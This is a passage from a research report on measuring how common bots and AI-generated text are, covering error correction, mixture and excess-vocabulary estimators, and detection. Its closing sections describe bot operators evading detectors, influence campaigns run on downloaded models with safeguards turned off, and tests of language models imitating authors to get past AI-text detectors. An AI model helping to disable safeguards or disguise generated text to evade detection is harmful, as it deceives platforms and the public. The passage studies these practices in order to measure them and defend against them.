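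Inactive accounts may have inflated other estimates. In *Bots among Us*, Münch, Puschmann and colleagues (2019) found that 11% of 91,000 influential German-speaking accounts scored above 0.75, and noted that this agreed with the 9% to 15% that Varol and colleagues had estimated. But their spot checks showed that inactivity raised scores, and they expected their estimate to drop once they allowed for it. The two estimates could easily agree without either being right, because both were uncorrected and came from versions of the same tool.

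### The replies from Botometer's developers

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, who built the tool's fourth version, wrote that they shared Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's concerns about errors. On average across six test collections, the new version raised precision from 52% to 64% and doubled sensitivity. The tool's FAQ had already warned against treating every account above an arbitrary threshold as a bot, though many studies did so.

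They disputed two parts of the test. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had assumed that no politician's account was automated, but media teams often run such accounts with scheduling tools, so some of the politicians' accounts that Botometer flagged might have been automated. The test also omitted accounts that Twitter had suspended, which may have made Botometer's precision and sensitivity look worse than they were.

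Rauchfleisch and Kaiser answered the first point by inspecting all 27 politicians' accounts that scored above 0.76. Only one showed automation, because its owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. Most of the others were inactive. This settles the point for these politicians, but the suspended accounts remain a gap.

Cresci and colleagues, who include members of the Botometer team, challenged the definition of a bot used in Gallwitz and Kreil's audits. A different definition could change whether automated news feeds count as bots, but it is unlikely to justify counting the accounts of people who had tweeted once and left.

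Both sides also recommend labelling accounts by hand. The developers' chapter *Social Bots* says that the best way to get accurate results for unfamiliar accounts is to label a batch of bots and humans from the population being studied and train a classifier on them, though it acknowledges that many projects lack the resources to do this. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking a substantial sample of Botometer's results, or every flagged account if possible.

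### The same calculation for AI text

Suppose that a detector flags 10% of web pages, has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of AI text. The first two figures are close to what Bestvater and colleagues found for English-language pages, while the 90% is an assumption. The corrected share is

(10 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 10.1%

About 91% of the flags are correct. Raising the false-positive rate by one point lowers the corrected share by one point, to 9.1%. In the Botometer example, the same error changed the result by five points.

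The text calculation is steadier mainly because the detector separates the two groups better. The gap between its sensitivity and false-positive rate is 89 points, compared with 17.5 for Botometer at the 0.76 threshold. Its flagged share is also ten times its false-positive rate, while Botometer's flagged share was only twice its false-positive rate. Text researchers can also use the control period to measure the false-positive rate.

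The sensitivity is less certain, and it makes a large difference:

| Assumed sensitivity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 18.4% |
| 36% | 25.7% |

The sensitivity in the last row is roughly what Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram on non-English text. If 10% of pages are flagged, the share that contain AI text could therefore be 10% or 25%.

Visokay and colleagues use a Bayesian model that treats the prevalence and both error rates as unknown, rather than inserting fixed error rates into the formula. It estimates all three together from the web pages, the pages from before 2022 and the labelled test collections. The estimated prevalence cannot fall below zero, and the final interval is appropriately wider because it includes uncertainty about the error rates.

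They estimate the share separately for groups of pages defined by language, length, type of domain and how well connected the site is. They let the false-positive rate differ between all these groups, but let sensitivity vary only by detector and language. Combining the groups gives a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026. For the years before ChatGPT, the model's estimate is well below the share that Open Pangram flagged. The interval is narrow partly because the sample is so large, and it would miss the true share if AI pages on the web were much harder to detect than the model allows.

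### Corrections for arXiv and Wikipedia

A study of arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before publication, uses a simpler correction. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, saying that many contained AI-generated text. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked whether reviews contained more of it than other papers, mainly by analysing titles and abstracts.

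One of their two methods, called Alpha, estimates the AI share of a whole group of papers from the adjectives in them. They ran it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the answer should have been close to zero. It gave 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. They used these figures as false-positive rates and assumed that the method missed nothing, which reduces the Rogan–Gladen formula to

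*p* = (*F* − *FPR*) / (1 − *FPR*)

For 2025, the corrected shares were 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers. Working backwards, the uncorrected estimates must have been about 38% and 20%, so the correction cut the gap between the two types from about 17 points to 9. With one false-positive rate for all papers, the researchers would have mistaken part of the method's bias against reviews for a difference in how people write them.

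Assuming that the method misses no AI text tends to make the corrected shares too low. If it caught only 80%, the share for reviews in 2025 would be about 37% instead of 28%. The correction also assumes that the error measured in 2020 to 2022 stayed the same, which Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge as a limitation.

Their other method was the commercial detector Pangram, which flagged none of the older papers, so they left its results uncorrected. It flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers in 2025. Its 2023 figures were 7.4% and 2.7%, lower than Alpha's 12.9% and 6.2%. Both methods show a higher share for reviews and a rise in both shares, but the rates of increase differ. Pangram's 2025 figure for reviews has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, because the researchers ran it on only 100 papers a month and at most a few of those would have been reviews.

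Reviews make up about 8% of computer science papers. Applying the corrected Alpha shares to all papers from 2025 gives about 3,400 reviews and 26,700 other papers that contain AI text. Banning reviews would therefore leave most of the papers with AI text, even though reviews are more likely to contain it.

In an earlier study, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated a minimum share without using a figure for sensitivity. They compared 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 with 2,965 from before March 2022, and set the thresholds of GPTZero and Binoculars to flag about 1% of the older articles. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new ones. They subtracted the 1% and reported that at least 4.36% of the new articles contained significant AI-generated text.

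The subtraction gives a minimum because *F* − *FPR* equals *p* × (*Se* − *FPR*), and *Se* − *FPR* cannot exceed 1. If GPTZero caught only half of the AI articles, the true share would have been about 9%. Brooks and colleagues did not try to estimate sensitivity, because they would have had to guess which models and prompts Wikipedia's editors used and how much they rewrote the output.

The minimum holds only if the old and new articles have the same false-positive rate. Years of editing might have changed the rate for the older articles. The researchers found that heavily edited articles had slightly higher AI scores, so the baseline was probably a little too high and the result a little too low. The figure covers new articles from one month of 2024, when writers were using much older models, so it can't be used to estimate the share on Wikipedia today.

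More recent studies also correct mainly for false positives. *SnapJudge* (2026) tracks AI text in mathematical proofs and the surrounding prose on arXiv. It uses a threshold meant to flag only 0.01% of human passages, and checks that rate on papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021. A threshold this strict leaves almost no false positives to subtract, but the detector may miss more AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) likewise checks for false positives on essays from before ChatGPT. They were rare when the researchers counted only essays that Pangram labelled "AI", and much more common when they also counted those labelled "mixed". The researchers could not estimate how much AI use Pangram missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI.

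### Estimating a share and judging an author

The correction does not help people whose writing is wrongly flagged. In the example with 10% of pages flagged, a sample of 10,000 pages would have 1,000 flags, about 90 of them on human-written pages. A researcher can subtract those 90 from the count without knowing which they are, but an editor who rejected every flagged page would also reject the work of about 90 people who had not used AI.

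The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common AI text is in the group the author belongs to. With the same detector, 91% of flags are correct if 10% of submissions contain AI text, but only 65% are correct if 2% do. An editor rarely knows which share applies and can't work it out from the detector's advertised false-positive rate.

Requiring two different detectors to agree makes a flag much more reliable. In the Wikipedia study, GPTZero flagged 156 new articles and Binoculars flagged 96, including 45 that both flagged. If their false positives were independent, they would be expected to jointly flag fewer than one new article by mistake, and they jointly flagged none of the older articles. But an editor who acts only on joint flags will miss more AI text, so a rule for accusing people should be stricter than a rule for measuring a share.

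Even a correct flag may not show that an author did anything wrong. Brooks and colleagues checked the history of the 45 articles and found that the creators of three had openly described them as translations. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of the computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 58% of them. Some of the other authors may have written the paper themselves and used a model for the abstract, perhaps because English was not their first language. The pair say they do not mean to judge individual authors or papers.

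Repeated flags on one author are weaker evidence than they seem, because false positives on the web cluster on particular sites and may cluster on particular writers too. Someone whose formal or formulaic style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of human texts at random, two texts by the same person would both be wrongly flagged only one time in 10,000.

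## Estimating a share without judging single items

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is AI-generated without flagging any single text. They work out what mix of known human and known AI text would produce the collection's word frequencies. The Alpha estimates for arXiv papers came from a method of this kind. Computer scientists call the general task "learning to quantify", and *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) describes a competition in it.

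### The mixture estimator

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, measured AI text in peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. They used reviews from before ChatGPT as human text, and prompted a language model to review papers to get AI text. In each set, they counted the share of sentences that contained each adjective. They then treated the sentences of newer reviews as a blend:

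(1 − α) × *P* + α × *Q*

*P* is the probability of a sentence in human text, *Q* is its probability in AI text, and α is the share of sentences that come from AI. The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate).

Suppose, in an invented example with only two words, that "crucial" appears in 10% of human sentences and 40% of AI ones, while "big" appears in 20% of human sentences and 5% of AI ones. If we treat the words as independent, as Liang and colleagues do, the probability that a sentence contains "crucial" but not "big" is 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% for a human sentence and 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% for an AI one. The table compares the counts in 1,000 new sentences with those expected at three values of α.

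| Words in the sentence | Observed | Expected, α = 10% | Expected, α = 20% | Expected, α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only "crucial" | 140 | 110 | 140 | 170 |
| Only "big" | 150 | 165 | 150 | 135 |
| Neither | 690 | 705 | 690 | 675 |

The counts fit α = 20% exactly. The product of the probabilities of all 1,000 sentences is about 100 times as large at 20% as at 10%, and about 44 times as large as at 30%. Real collections involve many more words and never fit perfectly, so a computer searches for the value of α that fits best.

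The example gives a good estimate of the share even though no sentence in it is clearly AI-generated. Of the 140 sentences with only "crucial", AI would have written 76 and people 64. Someone who flagged all 140 would be wrong about almost half of them and would report a share of 14%.

### Results for reviews and papers

To test the estimator, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI. The estimator's human word frequencies came only from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for later ICLR reviews and for another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, and within 2.4 points for the robotics conference CoRL. The best of three detectors they tried had errors of up to 6.2 points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 points on reviews from the other two conferences.

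Those detectors are now old, and trained classifiers can be much better at sorting single texts. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of research funded by a Japanese grant programme, the word-frequency method correctly labelled texts as human or AI 93.2% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a classifier based on the language model BERT. Some researchers do judge single papers by their wording. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applied a text-based detection algorithm to every abstract in its data.

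The estimated share of AI-modified sentences in ICLR reviews rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 conference. The share rose from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL. It was highest, at 16.9%, at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, though Liang and colleagues had no earlier EMNLP reviews for comparison. They found no significant rise in reviews for Nature portfolio journals. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. Having ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of human reviews barely changed the estimate, so the figures mostly exclude proofreading.

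Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the estimator to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They had a model summarise each human paragraph as an outline and then write a new paragraph from it, because asking the model to write a paper from its title would have produced invented results. This kept the content of the human and model-written paragraphs similar, so differences in wording came mainly from the model's style. On test mixtures made with papers from 2022, the error was always below 3.5 percentage points.

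| Abstracts from | AI-modified sentences, November 2022 | AI-modified sentences, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Nature portfolio journals | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics (arXiv) | 2.5% | 7.7% |

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the middle column is almost entirely error. Subtracting it leaves a rise of about 20 percentage points in computer science and 5 in mathematics. The team acknowledges that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

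These figures are also shares of sentences, not papers. The computer science figure would be the same whether 22.5% of authors had a model rewrite their whole abstract or every author had it rewrite 22.5% of their sentences. Disclosures would not settle which is closer to the truth, because only two of the 200 computer science papers from February 2024 that the researchers read mentioned using a language model for the writing.

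### Excess vocabulary

The mixture estimator needs examples of AI text, so researchers have to guess which models and prompts writers used. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adapting a method from studies of COVID-19 deaths, which compared the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years. The paper applies the same comparison to word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024.

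For each word, they projected the share of abstracts that would have contained it in 2024 if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued:

expected 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

Suppose a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022. If that rise continued at the same yearly rate, its expected share for 2024 would be 4.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.5%. If it appeared in 9% of 2024 abstracts, the excess is 3.5 percentage points. Unless something else made the word more popular, at least 3.5% of that year's abstracts must have gone through a language model. If a word became less common from 2021 to 2022, the method uses its 2022 share as the expected share.

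"Potential" had the largest excess of any single word, at 5.2 points. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it is so rare that it adds little to the total. In 2024, 454 words passed the team's threshold for excess use, compared with 190 in 2021. Nearly all the 2021 words were about the pandemic, such as "remdesivir", whereas nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, which a new research topic can't easily explain.

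Combining words raises the minimum, because an abstract without "potential" may contain "crucial". The team counted abstracts with at least one word from a set and compared this with the number expected. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. Averaging the two gives the main estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, and reached 41% for computational papers from China. But native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the words that models overuse, so the gap between countries may not reflect differences in use.

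The true share could be much higher than the minimum, for two reasons. Many AI-edited abstracts contain none of the marker words, and others contain a marker word that their authors would have used anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for the abstracts that would have contained a marker word anyway:

share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

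In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in their collection of open-access papers, against an expected 33%. The plain excess is 17 percentage points. The new formula gives 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%, which would be the exact share of AI-edited abstracts if all of them contained "these".

They then looked for sets of words so broad that almost every AI-edited text should contain at least one of the words, and treated the highest resulting minimum as an estimate of the share. The estimate for 2024 was 31% of abstracts, more than twice the earlier minimum, though the two collections of papers differ. By December 2025 it was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. A full paper counts if any part shows signs of a language model, so a single edited paragraph could be enough. In random 255-word passages, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

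Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing, which is consistent with a high share. They also tested their procedure on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within 2 points. But the simulation took the human word frequencies as known, so it did not test the projection, which extends a trend from 2018 to 2022 by three years. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the projection becomes less certain with time, since people may pick up or avoid words that the models use unusually often. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) found that some of these words became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept becoming more common.

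### BotPercent

The closest counterpart for bots is *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which estimates the share of bots in a whole community, such as the accounts that reply to a celebrity. Tan and colleagues merged public datasets with 1.2 million labelled accounts and trained several classifiers on account features, posts and follower networks. They then calibrated the scores, so that, for example, 70% of the accounts that a classifier scores at 0.7 should be bots. To do this, they rescaled each classifier's output by a single number, chosen on labelled accounts they had set aside. They combined the classifiers in a weighted sum.

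Researchers can estimate the share of bots by averaging calibrated scores, without classifying any account. If 100 accounts each have a 30% chance of being a bot, the expected number of bots is 30. BotPercent is designed to estimate the share of bots in a community, but its last step labels each account as a bot or a human, whichever is more likely, and counts the labels. It would therefore report no bots among those 100 accounts.

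Tan and colleagues tested BotPercent on ten communities from TwiBot-22 in which half of the accounts were bots. It overestimated the bot share by 3.9%, compared with 23.8% without calibration. It classified only 73% of individual accounts correctly, so the estimate was close because the humans it wrongly flagged and the bots it missed nearly cancelled out. If it wrongly flagged 27% of humans and missed 27% of bots, it would report about 32% bots in a community with 10%. The team reports accurate estimates for communities with between 10% and 90% bots, so the tool's error rates there must have been lower. TwiBot-22 was also one of the training datasets, which probably made the test easier.

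The team's best-known result concerns two polls that Musk ran on Twitter in 2022. According to BotPercent, about 8% to 14% of the accounts that liked, retweeted or commented on them were bots, and Tan and colleagues suggest that bots could have changed the outcomes. Nobody outside Twitter could see who voted, but if the same percentages applied to voters, bots could have decided the poll on reinstating Donald Trump, which passed by 51.8% to 48.2%. If 8% of voters were bots, about 73% of those bots would have had to vote for reinstatement to change the result. Bots could not have decided the poll on whether Musk should step down as chief executive, which ended 57.5% to 42.5%, because even if they cast 14% of the votes, all for the winning side, that side would still have won without them.

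BotPercent also found more bots in replies to cryptocurrency celebrities than to those in other fields, and more in replies to partisan news outlets than to centrist ones. These comparisons would be misleading if BotPercent's errors differed between communities. Tan and colleagues warn that the method is more likely to label new users as bots, so a topic that attracts many newcomers could appear to have more bots than it does.

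### The base-rate problem without flags

A whole-collection estimate accuses nobody, but the arithmetic of false positives remains. In the two-word example, "crucial" appeared in 160 of the 1,000 sentences, or 16%. Using that word alone, the share of AI sentences is

(16 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 20%

This has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the word's frequency in human text as the false-positive rate. If economists have always used "crucial" in 16% of their sentences, a researcher who applied the 10% reference to economics would estimate that 20% of the text was AI-generated when none of it was.

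Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, found errors nearly this large in real data. They sorted journal abstracts into 234 groups by country and field, and had a language model rephrase up to 2,000 abstracts from 2020 in each group. They pooled the originals and the rephrased versions across all groups as the reference for a mixture estimator, then ran it on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The average estimate was below 1% in mathematics but 17% in economics and management. It was 9% for the United States and at most about 1% for Russia. The large differences disappeared when they shuffled the group labels, so chance cannot explain them.

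Wu and Yao then gave each group its own reference. The average false estimate stayed at roughly 4% to 5%, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 points to 1.6. Matched references make comparisons between fields much fairer, though researchers still have to subtract the remaining false estimate. Compared with the matched references, the common reference overestimated AI use in 2025 most in the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, and underestimated it in countries such as Japan and Brazil.

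The estimate also depends on the AI reference. Two mixture studies of computer science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024 estimated shares of 35% and 18%, a difference that Holzwarth and colleagues attribute to the choice of prompts and models. Researchers sometimes borrow a reference from another kind of writing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used word frequencies from computer science abstracts to estimate AI text in both papers and peer reviews. Reviewers praise and criticise in ways that abstracts rarely do, so a reference made from older reviews would have been safer for the reviews.

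The excess-vocabulary method needs no reference sample of AI text, but its estimate depends heavily on a projection of how often people would have used the marker words without AI. Among full papers from the United States, 93% contained at least one marker word in 2022, and 97% did in 2025. If the expected figure for 2025 was 95%, the formula gives (97 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 40%, close to the 39% that Holzwarth and colleagues report. An expected figure of 96% would give 25%, so a one-point error in the projection changes the estimate by 15 points. A small error in the false-positive rate of a weak bot classifier has a similar effect.

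Calibrated scores depend on the base rate. Suppose researchers calibrate a classifier on a set in which half of the accounts are bots, and bots are twice as likely as humans to get a certain score. Two-thirds of the accounts with that score are then bots. On a platform where only 10% of accounts are bots, 18% of the accounts with that score would be bots, so averaging the original probabilities would greatly overstate the share. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) found in experiments that the errors of several estimation methods grew as their scores became less well calibrated.

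Statisticians can adjust for a change in the base rate if bots and humans otherwise look the same as before, but adjusting is harder when the bots or humans themselves change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that most tests of these estimators had varied only the proportions of the two classes. Liang and colleagues also mainly varied the proportions in their test mixtures, which helps explain how an estimator can be accurate to within a few points in validation and still be 17 points wrong for economics.

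Matching the reference to the population is easier for biomedical abstracts than for the web. The sites that Visokay and colleagues sampled include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and a Zurich city council, and no single set of human word frequencies would suit all three. The team scored individual pages instead, and its separate false-positive rates for different kinds of page serve much the same purpose as Wu and Yao's separate references. For Twitter accounts, a mixture estimator would need a sample of known human accounts and a sample representative of bots in general, but bot researchers have never had a representative sample of bots.

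## Evasion by bot operators and by publishers of AI text

Correcting a flagged share works only if the detector misses the same proportion of bots or AI text in the population as it did in tests. Evasion, deliberately changing an account or text so that a detector misses it, breaks that assumption. Bot operators have practised it for more than a decade. Most publishers of AI text have less reason to evade detection, but tests show that fairly simple changes can get a text past a detector.

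### Bots that pass as people

Cresci divides the history of Twitter bots into three waves. Until about 2011, most bots had few followers and obvious signs of automation. Second-wave bots had fuller profiles, followed one another to look popular and no longer repeated the same message. A classifier published in 2013 detected them, but it failed on the third wave, which studies described from 2016 on. These bots had many real followers and posted a little spam among many harmless tweets.

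In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) tested how well these newer bots passed as human. One group of 991 accounts had worked for a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers, and they tweeted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and YouTube videos. Some real users tried to talk to them. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted him within minutes. A second group promoted a mobile app, and a third advertised products on Amazon.

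The researchers left the accounts alone for years and then checked which ones Twitter had suspended:

| Accounts | Number | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3,474 | 0.2% |
| Newer bots: retweeters of the candidate | 994 | 4.6% |
| Newer bots: app promoters | 3,457 | 3.9% |
| Newer bots: Amazon advertisers | 467 | 0% |
| Older bots: general spam | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| Older bots: scam links | 100 | 99% |
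| Bought fake followers | 3,351 | 73.5% |

In summarising these results, Cresci's later survey reports that Twitter removed about 5% of the newer bots and 60% of the older ones. The 60% comes mostly from the fake followers, which are very simple accounts. Without them, the figure for older bots is only 17%. An account's behaviour therefore mattered more than its age, and some bots from 2009 survived about as well as the newer ones.

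The same team ran the experiment in which people recognised only 24% of newer bots. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided. The researchers kept only participants who passed a test that included older bots, which selected for people who were good at recognising that kind. The panel flagged 8% of the real people and 8% of the bots that retweeted the candidate, so it could not distinguish those bots from humans.

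The team then compared several detection methods on two test sets, each half real people and half newer bots. The table gives the share of bots that each method caught:

| Method | Candidate's retweeters | Amazon advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot (later Botometer) | 21% | 95% |
| The 2013 classifier | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering, mainly by tweet content | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
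| "Digital DNA" | 97% | 86% |

A bot detector's sensitivity on one group of bots can be a poor guide to its sensitivity on another. BotOrNot caught nearly all of one group of newer bots but missed four-fifths of another, even though Twitter had suspended almost none of the bots in either group.

### Looking for groups that act alike

The two most successful methods compare accounts with each other. Digital DNA turns each account's actions into a string of letters. If A stands for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, three accounts might have the strings ACTTTAC, CTTTACA and TCTTTAC, which all contain CTTTAC. People's strings soon diverge, while accounts run by the same program can share very long sequences. The method looks for a group with a suspiciously long shared sequence and labels its members bots.

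Another method that Cresci and colleagues examined compares a whole group of accounts with a normal group. If an unusual number of a politician's followers joined Twitter in the same month, for example, someone has probably added bots. The method shows that a group contains bots but not which accounts they are.

These methods are based on the idea that an operator can make each bot look human, but the bots still all have to do the same job. The candidate's bots, for example, had to retweet the candidate. Bots that acted independently would be less useful to the operator.

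But the test favoured group methods. The researchers had labelled the bots by looking for similarities between accounts, so any bot that behaved unlike the others was less likely to be in the test. The method that clusters accounts by links and hashtags at first put every account in one cluster, and it worked only after the team replaced part of it. Hays and colleagues also found that a single question can separate the humans in this dataset from the bots.

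In Cresci's survey of 236 published detectors, new methods that analyse groups of accounts outnumbered new single-account methods for the first time in 2018. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) applied a group method to five cases on Twitter and recommended using such methods alongside single-account classifiers. Group methods can miss small or loosely coordinated botnets and can flag people who coordinate closely, such as a party's volunteers, so a count of coordinated accounts is a poor substitute for a count of bots.

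Cresci also points out that researchers usually start developing a new detector only after finding bots that existing detectors miss, so operators can use those bots freely until the new detector is ready. He suggests that researchers simulate the next generation of bots and test detectors on them in advance, though the simulated bots may not resemble the ones operators will build.

### Accounts run with language models

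Language models let bots write varied posts and hold conversations. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described a Twitter botnet that appeared to use ChatGPT. When ChatGPT refused improper requests, it often used the words "as an AI language model". They found the botnet because its operator had carelessly let some bots post these refusals as tweets.

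A search for the phrase returned tweets from 9,112 accounts. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of them and found that 76 were probably people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Several of the other 24 kept linking to the same three websites, which led the researchers to a botnet of 1,140 accounts that they named fox8, after one of the sites. Fox8 made up about 13% of the accounts in the search, but 24% of the sample looked like bots, so other operators had probably made the same mistake.

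Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. They posted stolen selfies and a natural-looking mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Botometer caught almost none of them with its threshold at the middle of the scale, and Yang and Menczer say that even experts could not easily judge the accounts one at a time. The accounts were easier to recognise as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with much less variation than among ordinary users. The three websites also showed signs of a common owner, including the same internet address and registration dates no more than a day apart.

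Text detectors did not reliably identify the fox8 bots. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals, which almost certainly came from ChatGPT. An OpenAI detector did better, so the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On a test set of 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 humans, the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84.

Yang and Menczer then applied this threshold to 1,986 accounts drawn from a random sample of tweets, and it flagged 815 (41%). They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to ordinary phrases such as "thank you" and "amen". The method was useless on a platform where such bots were still rare, although it had seemed accurate when half of the accounts were bots.

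Later tests of commercial products show that detectors have improved on short text. Researchers can also combine weak evidence from many posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) inserted GPT-written messages into real social media data and recovered the artificial campaigns by pooling a detector's results by user, time and topic. Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI text and coordinated activity. Pooling reduces random errors, but it would not have helped with the people who tweeted "amen", because the detector made the same mistake each time.

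Yang and Menczer expected operators to filter out refusals or switch to models without safeguards. By 2026 some had switched. Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the New York Times (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, 2026) that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used freely downloadable Chinese models to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards, so a search for refusals would probably have found nothing. The reporters still described the campaigns as crude.

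*NYT*, a Jerusalem Post summary of the investigation, gives figures for one company, IntelEye of Tel Aviv. Its co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational and their comments did little to boost engagement. He described the work as defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns. Bought accounts can come with years of history, so an account's age is a weaker clue to whether it is a bot.

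Platforms and AI companies have also reported such activity. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a chapter on influence operations that use AI, and TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. We cannot estimate how common bots are from these disclosures, because they leave out the accounts that the companies missed.

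AI companies have another source of evidence because they can see how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Anthropic's model Claude to produce articles. Developers cannot watch for misuse this way once someone downloads a model and runs it privately.

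### The loss of free Twitter data

As bots were changing, outside researchers lost much of their access to data about them. In 2023 Twitter ended free use of its API, the interface through which researchers downloaded tweets, profiles and follower lists. Yang and Menczer had used it to find the fox8 botnet, and warned that repeating their study or finding new botnets might become impossible.

Without data on recent accounts, researchers cannot draw a sample, label new kinds of bot, retrain a classifier or check the accounts it flags. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which proposes a detector for bots that use language models, says that these bots have made existing classifiers notably less accurate. It still cites an estimate by Varol and colleagues, based on tweets from late 2015, that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts are bots.

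Researchers who study AI text on the web are better off because Common Crawl publishes its snapshots for free, so anyone can run a new detector on both old and new pages. These researchers would face similar trouble if many more sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

### Tests on disguised AI text

The research group Epoch AI tested whether language models could avoid detection by imitating a particular writer. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, five each from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. For each author, it showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the five passages and asked for a new piece in the same style. For comparison, each model also wrote on the same topic from a basic prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Epoch AI then ran the 297 imitations and 297 comparison texts through three commercial detectors,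 as available in June 2026.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Imitations missed, all types | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors caught nearly all of the models' ordinary writing, but the imitations were harder to detect, especially in science. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only four of Claude's, although groups this small leave wide margins of error. The imitated authors were well known, and their work may have been in the models' training data. An unknown writer's style might be harder to copy from five passages.

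Pangram and GPTZero sometimes returned a "mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because a model had written the whole text. Counting it as a detection would lower the share of imitations missed from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero. The lower rates are more relevant to web estimates that combine AI-generated and AI-edited pages.

Other writers use "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to make it look human-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the same three brands of detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. Each of four language models wrote a matching passage for every human one. The researchers then ran all the AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT.

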